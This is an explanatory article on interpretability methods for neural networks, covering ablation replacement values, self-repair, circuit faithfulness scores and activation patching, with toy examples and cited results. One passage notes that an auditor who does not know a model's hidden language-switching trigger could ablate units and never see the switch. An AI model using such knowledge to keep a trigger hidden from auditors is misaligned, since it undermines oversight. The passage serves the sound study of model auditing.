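# Working out what units inside a neural network do by perturbing them, with ordinary, artificial and blank inputs

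## Units, inputs and interventions

In a perturbation experiment, a researcher overwrites the value of some part of a trained neural network, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and records what changes. Such experiments are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the field's aim as finding the components that cause a given behaviour. Training produces these components by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. The experiments are easy to run, but their results depend on the input the network is processing, and researchers sometimes don't have the relevant input.

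In these experiments, a unit is any internal part of the network that a researcher can set separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space, or a feature that a second network has learned. A unit's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

### From input to output

A network receives its input as numbers, which for an image are the brightnesses of the pixels. A layer multiplies these numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each resulting value is the activation of one neuron. The next layer takes these activations as its input, and so on up to the output, which might be one score for each kind of object an image could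 show.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector, its embedding. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no computation itself but lets layers pass information to one another.

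Two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs), read the stream's current value, compute something from it, and write the result back by adding it to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token, and others determine what it carries over from that token. A feed-forward block treats each position separately and contains the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors. The incoming weights detect a pattern, and the block adds the outgoing weights to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation.

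The last matrix, called the unembedding, turns the final state of the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total to give probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the token "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "Rome" has a logit of 9. The logit difference is 3, so "Paris" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Rome". Both probabilities are divided by the same total, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason for using the logit difference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers the logit difference between a right answer and a distractor often more informative than the raw probability of a single token.

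Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the logits into a direct contribution from each head and each feed-forward block. This split omits any effect a component has by changing the inputs of later components. An intervention also captures these indirect effects, because the later layers recompute their outputs from the changed inputs.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

The neuron is the obvious unit to perturb, and it works well for some neurons in image networks, which activate for curves of a certain orientation and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that neurons with one clear meaning are rare in large language models. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by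 using a different direction for each feature and letting the directions overlap slightly.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It stores three colours in only two numbers: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spread evenly round a circle. A mixture is the sum of its arrows, each scaled by the amount of that colour. The first number varies with all three colours, so a researcher who treated it as a neuron would find it polysemantic. Different mixtures can also give the same two numbers. A dark red with a third of full red and nothing else lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. This ambiguity disappears if no mixture contains more than two of the three colours. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that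 most features must be absent on any one input.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a small ReLU network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon, with the ReLU filtering out some of the interference. These are toy networks, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons may also have causes other than a shortage of dimensions, since *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which they arose from regularisation (a penalty applied during training) or from noise.

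If features are directions, then directions are the better units. A direction's activation is the dot product of the network's state with it, and one can raise that activation by adding a multiple of the direction to the state. For the residual stream there is hardly an alternative, because rotating the stream together with all the weights that touch it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special standing. Sometimes a researcher can construct a direction from a contrast, for instance by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". To find directions without knowing in advance what to contrast, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector a as a few active features out of many:

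    z = ReLU(E·a + b)        (encoder)
    â = D·z + c              (decoder)

Here z has many more entries than a. Training makes the reconstruction â close to a while penalising the sum of the entries of z, so most of them are zero on any given input. Each feature has a row of E, which determines when it activates, and a column of D, which is the direction it contributes when it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair, with one part that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it.

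SAE features are often easier to describe than neurons, but they depend on the SAE as well as the network under study. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how one "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with a million features became two in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. Cirillo and colleagues add that an SAE may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for. So the experimenter chooses what counts as "the unit for San Francisco" before the experiment starts.

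### Three questions about a unit

One can ask which inputs activate a unit, what its activation changes downstream, and what job it does in the network as a whole. Two units can match on one of these and differ completely on another, though people often answer one question and treat the others as settled. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that two features of a perfectly accurate SAE can write in the same direction yet never be active together, and two others can always be active together yet write in unrelated directions.

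The text that activates a feature often differs in meaning from the tokens the feature promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, describing separately the text that activated each feature and the tokens that became likelier when they amplified it. One feature activated on talk of tourism and promoted "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Another activated on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Of the 215 features for which both descriptions passed their tests, 70.7% had two different meanings. This includes 63.7% whose meanings had an intelligible link, as with tourism and its destinations, and about 7% with no established link. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that the two meanings usually differed, because a language model helped to sort the cases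 and the count excludes features that could not be adequately described.

Other measures give similar results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of two Gemma 2 models in two ways. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction favours, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those favoured tokens. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late layers. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compared the features that an input activated most strongly with the features that the output was most sensitive to, and found an average overlap of 18.06%.

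A feature's role in the network is harder to establish than what activates it or what it promotes in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes words to do with war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact suggests alone. However, a plausible explanation linking a feature's inputs and outputs is still a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues score such explanations by asking a language model whether the link is coherent and supported by the evidence from both inputs and outputs. This is a reasonable filter, but it does not test whether the network relies on the feature for that purpose, or whether other parts would do the same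 work without it. Zhao's stricter standard also requires an explanation to predict what happens on new examples and under new interventions.

### Correlation and intervention

Watching a unit while the network runs can answer only the question about inputs. A network of two lines is enough to show it:

    u = ReLU(x),   v = ReLU(x)
    y = 2v

Both u and v track the positive part of x exactly and correlate perfectly with the output y, so recording them cannot tell them apart. But nothing downstream takes u as input. When x = 3, the output is 6. It stays at 6 if u is forced to any other value, but drops to 0 if v is forced to zero.

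The do-notation from causal inference marks this difference. P(y | u = 0) is the distribution of y over inputs where u happens to be zero, and on those inputs y is always zero too. P(y | do(u = 0)) is the distribution of y when somebody sets u to zero and lets everything else run, in which case y keeps whatever value it had. Interpretability papers often write the same operation as h ← h′, meaning "replace the state h with h′ and continue".

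Real networks contain cases like u. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. Zhao warns that a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the property. Perturbing neurons, by contrast, tests counterfactuals and so gives causal evidence, which Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) count as a key benefit in *Toward Transparent AI*. They also note that the effect of perturbing a neuron can depend on which other neurons are perturbed at the same time. If the second line above were y = max(u, v), removing either unit alone would do nothing, while removing both would set the output to zero. A single intervention measures an effect, but establishing a unit's function takes several interventions and an argument.

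The common interventions are ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a fixed or unrelated value; activation patching, which replaces it with the unit's activation from a run on another chosen input; and stimulation, which raises the activation or adds the unit's direction to the network's state.

Physiologists used this logic on brains long before anyone applied it to artificial networks. They destroyed a piece of tissue and noted what the animal could no longer do, or passed a current through tissue and noted what the animal did. Neuroscience also offers a precedent for the warning against relying on recordings alone. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to determine the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its units came to respond most strongly to much the same input patterns as neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers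 believed detected edges or bars. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also consider a neuron's "projective field", its connections to later stages of processing.

### Which input the network is given

An intervention happens during a run, and a run needs an input. In the first version of the two-line network, set x to −1. Now v is zero already, and ablating it changes nothing, although v is the only unit that matters. For this reason researchers usually report an average. If m is the quantity they measure, such as a logit difference, and D is the input distribution, meaning a collection of inputs with their frequencies, then the effect of setting u to a value a is

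    average over x in D of [ m(x, do(u = a)) − m(x) ]

and a different D can give a different answer for the same unit.

The inputs fall into three categories, though the borders between them are not sharp. Ordinary inputs are examples of the material the network normally works on, including examples that show the behaviour in question. Artificial or unrelated inputs include random noise, images that an algorithm has optimised to excite a neuron, and passages of text chosen without regard to the unit. With blank or no inputs, the researcher either supplies something meant to carry no information, such as a white image, or works from the weights without running the network. Arad and colleagues use "In my experience," as a neutral prompt, but it is neutral only compared with other prompts, since the model still has a definite internal state after processing it and some continuations are still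 more likely than others.

Ordinary inputs are the natural choice, but researchers may lack suitable ones for at least three reasons. The training data may be private, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that finding inputs that activate a feature can be nearly impossible if the examples that would explain it are not public. A feature may also never activate on the data a researcher has. The same researchers found that such "dead" features made up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma 2. Finally, the behaviour may have a trigger known only to the group that trained the model. *Language-Switching Triggers* traces how a trigger switches the language a model writes in, using a model that the researchers could run with the trigger present. An auditor who did not know the trigger could ablate one unit after another on a great deal of ordinary text and never measure an effect on the switch,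 because the switch would never happen.

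## Ablation: removing a unit and choosing what replaces it

Ablation shows how a network performs without a unit's information about the current input. The next layer still multiplies the unit's activation by a weight, so researchers have to replace that activation with another value. They have used several replacement values, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit.

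Two early studies of image networks mainly replaced the removed units' activations with zero. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from image classifiers. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned to generalise, and units that activated selectively for one class of image mattered no more than unselective ones. Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, found units that activated for particular objects. Switching off a few units in a scene classifier made it worse at recognising particular kinds of scene, and switching off the units for trees in an image generator removed trees from its pictures.

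### Six replacement values

Write a(x) for the unit's activation on the input x, and D for the input distribution. The main kinds of ablation replace a(x) with the following:

    zero             0
    mean             the average of a(x′) over x′ in D
    resample         a(x′), for an x′ drawn at random from D
    Gaussian noise   a(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)
    peak             the midpoint of the bin that a(x′) falls into most often
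    optimal          the constant that minimises the average loss over D

We can split a unit's activation on input x into its average and its deviation from that average, a(x) = μ + δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resampling replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), the deviation on another input x′. A resampled value is always one the unit produces on some input, but the mean may not be. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on 60% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 4, which it never outputs.

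Peak ablation would set that neuron to 0. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed the method on the hypothesis that a neuron has a default activation when nothing relevant is present and departs from it when something is. Peak ablation holds the neuron at that default. To compare methods, they ablated random sets of attention neurons in four transformers. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Resampling reduced it to between 18% and 27%, but this was an unusually harsh version that took activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. An image transformer did about equally well with all three constants, and when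 90% of the neurons in the language model RoBERTa were ablated, zero ablation did better than peak ablation.

Gaussian noise differs from the other five because the new value still depends on x. If σ is small compared with the unit's normal range, later layers can recover most of the original information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson therefore call it a partial ablation, and reserve "total ablation" for replacements that don't depend on the input. One well-known use of noise is to trace where a language model retrieves a fact. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and asks the model where the tower is. When Li and Janson did this to GPT-2 XL, the probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%. When they replaced the same embeddings with the same constant for every prompt, it fell to 8.7%.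 The smaller drop with noise is consistent with some information about the subject remaining.

### A unit that always outputs 3

Suppose a network has to report whether a number x, always between −1 and 1, is positive. One of its units outputs 3 on every input, and the output neuron compares a sum with a threshold:

    u = 3
    y = 1 if x + u > 3, otherwise y = 0

With u at 3, the output is 1 exactly when x is positive. Zero ablation changes the condition to x > 3, which never holds, so the network misses every positive number. Mean ablation, resampling and replacing u with its peak value all leave u at 3, so they change nothing. Gaussian noise shifts the threshold at random, so the network makes mistakes when x is close to zero, even though u carried no information about x.

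Both the zero result and the mean result are correct. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs the unit's output at all, and it does, because the threshold depends on it. Mean ablation tests whether the network needs that output to vary with the input, and it doesn't. Mean ablation is therefore the right test for finding the part of the network that detects positive numbers, while zero ablation is the right one for someone who plans to delete the unit to save memory.

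Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a case of this kind in a small transformer whose workings were known exactly, because a program called Tracr had compiled it from a few lines of code. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the network fails, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, the subset of units and connections that performs the task. They then gave three circuit-finding algorithms lower scores for missing it, although all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues used the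 circuit defined by resampling as the correct answer, and had every algorithm score connections rather than whole components, all three recovered it perfectly.

Whether information is constant depends on the input distribution. Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". Every such sentence calls for a name, so the information that a name comes next is constant across the prompts, and mean ablation preserves it. Miller and colleagues therefore advise using zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for producing a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism for selecting which name.

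### One head, two verdicts

In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which units behave like the constant 3, and the choice of replacement can reverse a finding. In May 2026 a researcher looked for the attention head that drives one SAE feature in layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The feature activates when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The researcher tested it on 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appeared and A later appeared again. Zero-ablating head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drives the feature. But replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%.

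One explanation is that the feature depends on head 3's average output, as the threshold above depends on the constant 3. Another is that the head never outputs exactly zero in normal operation, so setting its output to zero disturbed the feature for reasons unrelated to repetition. The mean result isn't decisive either, because every test sequence contained a repetition. The mean may therefore include part of the head's response to repetition, in which case mean ablation would understate the head's role. A mean taken over text without repetitions would help to distinguish these possibilities. The change of sign matters more than the exact percentages, on which I would put little weight because they come from one run on one layer of one model.

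Zero and mean ablation often agree. In the same experiment, ablating head 6 reduced another feature by about 30% with both methods. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. Both methods ranked the first feed-forward block as the most important group. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely, which seems the right reading.

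### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask a more definite question: what is the best the network could have done on a task without this unit? They argue that an ablation can do harm by deleting information that later layers needed or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier receives two equally common inputs and relies on one unit to tell them apart. If the unit's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher resamples and happens to insert the other input's activation, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures what the unit contributed. Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

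To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson choose the replacement that does the least damage. Let M(x) be the network's prediction on x, and let L measure how far one prediction is from another. Then

    g(c)  = average over x in D of L( M(x, do(u = c)), M(x) )
    c*    = the value of c that minimises g(c)
    Δ_opt = g(c*)

The constant c* is the replacement and Δ_opt is the unit's importance. L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. Here it compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's rather than with the correct answers. For a unit that outputs a vector, c is a vector too. No formula gives c* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve on it by gradient descent.

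No other total ablation can give a smaller loss than replacing the unit with c*. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of g(c) over the values it might take, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. Zero, mean and peak ablation each use a single constant, so they can't do better either. Since c* carries no more information about the input than any other constant, Li and Janson attribute all the excess loss under the other methods to spoofing. The mean is optimal if everything downstream of the unit is linear and L is the squared error.

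One comparison of ablation methods used the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, and so changes little besides the information about the names.

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
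|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, a better constant would have avoided nearly 90% of the damage that zero ablation did. The method also changed how components ranked, bringing the ranking closer to the one from counterfactual ablation. This favours the method only if one already trusts counterfactual ablation, though Li and Janson give a reasonable argument for trusting it where suitable sentence pairs exist.

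Optimal ablation has weaknesses, which its developers acknowledge. If a unit always gives strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value for it, and some spoofing will remain. Because the constant is fitted to make the network perform well, it may also activate mechanisms that the network didn't previously use for the task. Optimal ablation doesn't replace zero ablation for every purpose. For the unit that always outputs 3, the optimal constant is 3 and the importance is zero, so the method gives the same result as mean ablation and doesn't show that the threshold depends on the unit.

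### Scores for whole circuits

Researchers also use ablation to test a proposed circuit, by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran such a test on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Keeping eight components at one position was enough to preserve a prediction when zeros replaced every other neuron and attention output at that position. Eight components chosen at random preserved none of 115 predictions. Tests like this replace so much of the network that the result can depend heavily on which replacement values the researcher chooses.

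Miller and colleagues examined this problem in 2024, mainly with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit's faithfulness score is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one when only the circuit is intact, as a percentage of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% using mean ablation. They had replaced the outputs of whole components rather than single connections, and had left the circuit's components intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them.

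Changing any of these choices affected the score. Ablating connections instead of components raised it substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others scored below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong one. The combination closest to how Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit had a median well above 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher figures than averaging first. Scores also varied widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation is specified.

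In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia language models. They scored each circuit once with only its chosen connections intact, and once with every outgoing connection of its components intact. The second, more lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that circuits with different connections did the same job. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. So even when the ablation method is fixed, a high score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that would pass. Li and Janson found that the choice of method changes how well the hand-made IOI circuit compares with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-made one, while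 under the other methods even smaller circuits had about 85% less.

### No effect, so not involved?

A unit can play a part in a behaviour even when ablating it changes nothing, mainly because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of ablating layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most likely token. The total effect is the change in that logit after ablating the layer and letting all later layers recompute. They ablated layers by resampling activations from 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to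 be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer should also harm the later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

To find out why, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after the ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer once an earlier one was removed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster whose heads grew back. Late feed-forward blocks often lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Around the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

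A toy version, adapted from theirs, shows how complete the masking can be:

    u = s
    b = 0 if u = s, otherwise b = s
    y = u + b

The output equals the input s. If a researcher sets unit u to zero while s is 5, unit b becomes 5 and the output doesn't change. Ablating b alone doesn't change the output either, because b is already zero. The researcher has to ablate both to see that the output depends on them.

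Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, as some researchers had suspected it might, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, which encourages redundancy. The study covered only one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested single attention heads in several families of models on general text. They measured self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head was ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution,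 so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step before the unembedding in which the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream longer. Removing that head shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger, including the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of the repair. Zero ablation tends to distort the length most. For one head followed only by this normalisation, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head's output had contributed positively to it.

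Another part of self-repair comes from later neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the head's job. "Self-repair" therefore covers several different processes, some of which are side effects of the intervention.

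Some backups are genuine, though. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the IOI task, where three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference between the names by only a little, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified as backups, roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response was compensating for the missing heads. Normalisation alone doesn't explain this, because the backups stood out even more clearly when the researchers held the LayerNorm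 divisor fixed.

They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit while the rest of the network is intact, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero. To find backups, they ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and look for candidates whose effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead began by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40. The researcher therefore has to know the main mechanism before using this method.

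How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda argue that components differ so much in importance that incomplete repair will seldom hide the major ones, though it may cause errors with borderline cases. That seems right for listing important heads. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to say that a particular unit has nothing to do with a behaviour, since a single null result can't support that claim.

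### Large effect, so this is its function?

The opposite inference can also fail. Zeroing the unit that always outputs 3 destroys the network's ability to recognise positive numbers, even though the unit detects nothing. In a larger network, such a unit might be necessary for every task, and a researcher who tested only one task would probably name the unit after it.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether ablating a task's circuit damages that task more than others. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, from five language models, then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. With circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. A second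 method of finding circuits gave a gap of 5.4 points. For most tasks, removing the circuits did more damage than removing random sets of the same size, but the damage extended to nearly all the tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks. The conclusions held under mean ablation as well as the zero ablation used in the main experiments, so zero ablation alone doesn't explain the general damage.

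Smaller units gave more specific results. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit. However, the neurons that mattered varied from one example to the next. Under the first method, a task's shared circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on a given example, compared with 88.6% for the larger components. So a neuron can be important to one addition problem without being part of how the model does addition in general.

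Addition was also the only task for which ablating the larger components gave a clear result. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in the circuit it was paired with, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This large difference is much better evidence of a function than the 95% loss alone.

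## Activation patching: moving a unit's value from one run to another

Ablating a unit disturbs all the information it carries. On a sentence about Mary and John, an attention head's output might reflect which name comes next, that a name comes next, and that the text is in English, and losing any of these can do damage. Activation patching is more selective. A researcher replaces the head's activation with the one it had on a second, similar sentence, which changes only the information that differs between the two. The counterfactual ablation that Li and Janson used as their reference method is a form of activation patching.

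### Two sentences, three runs

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences for the IOI task from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong name. To find the heads responsible, a researcher can take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and proceed as follows.

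1. Clean run: run the model on this sentence and save every head's activation.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer is now John.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's activation with the saved one from the clean run. The later layers recompute as usual.
4. Metric: in each run, record m, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and calculate how much of the lost difference the patch restored.

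Repeating steps 3 and 4 for all 144 heads gives a score for each. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the score so that 0 means no improvement on the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

    recovery = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Suppose m is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching one head brings it to 2, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. But a patch that only removed the model's preference, leaving the two names equally likely, would bring m to 0, a recovery of 0.5. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends checking each answer's score as well as the difference between them.

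Using the probability of "Mary" as the metric can hide heads that work against the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs this probability averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. GPT-2 small has two such heads, and patching found only one of them when measured by probability but both when measured by logit difference.

Patching a head affects everything after it. Wang and colleagues therefore also used path patching, in which the new activation reaches only selected later components, to separate direct from indirect influence. They combined several such experiments to identify a circuit of 26 heads. When the second "John" appears, duplicate token heads detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name mover heads' attention away from John. The name movers attend to Mary and copy that name to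 the output. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by another route. The circuit also contains the two negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely, and eight backup name movers. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

### What the second sentence holds fixed

Patching can find a unit only if the unit's activation differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. The table adapts their list of corruptions to the sentence about the store.

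| Names in the corrupted sentence (clean: Mary, John … John) | What changes | What stays the same and so remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | The right name and its position | That one name occurs twice |
| John, Mary … Mary | The right name | Its position, and that one name occurs twice |
| Mary, John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice | The two names at the start |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether one occurs twice | The grammar, and that a name comes next |

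The choice strongly affects the results. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second mention of John, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start instead. Wang and colleagues used unrelated names, as in the last row, even for their mean ablations, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

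Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes between the two inputs for exploring, since these narrow down what each component tracks. They suggest broad changes for confirming a circuit, since these vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Even a broad change leaves something constant, so researchers reporting a patching result should state what the two inputs had in common.

### Random noise as the corruption

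In many early experiments, including the Eiffel Tower one described earlier, researchers corrupted the run with Gaussian noise instead of using a second sentence. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping the important tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

One experiment on GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the clean outputs of several adjacent feed-forward blocks at a time. When noise was used to corrupt the prompts, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model retrieves the fact. This peak was two to five times higher than the one with replaced tokens, depending on how many blocks were restored together. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

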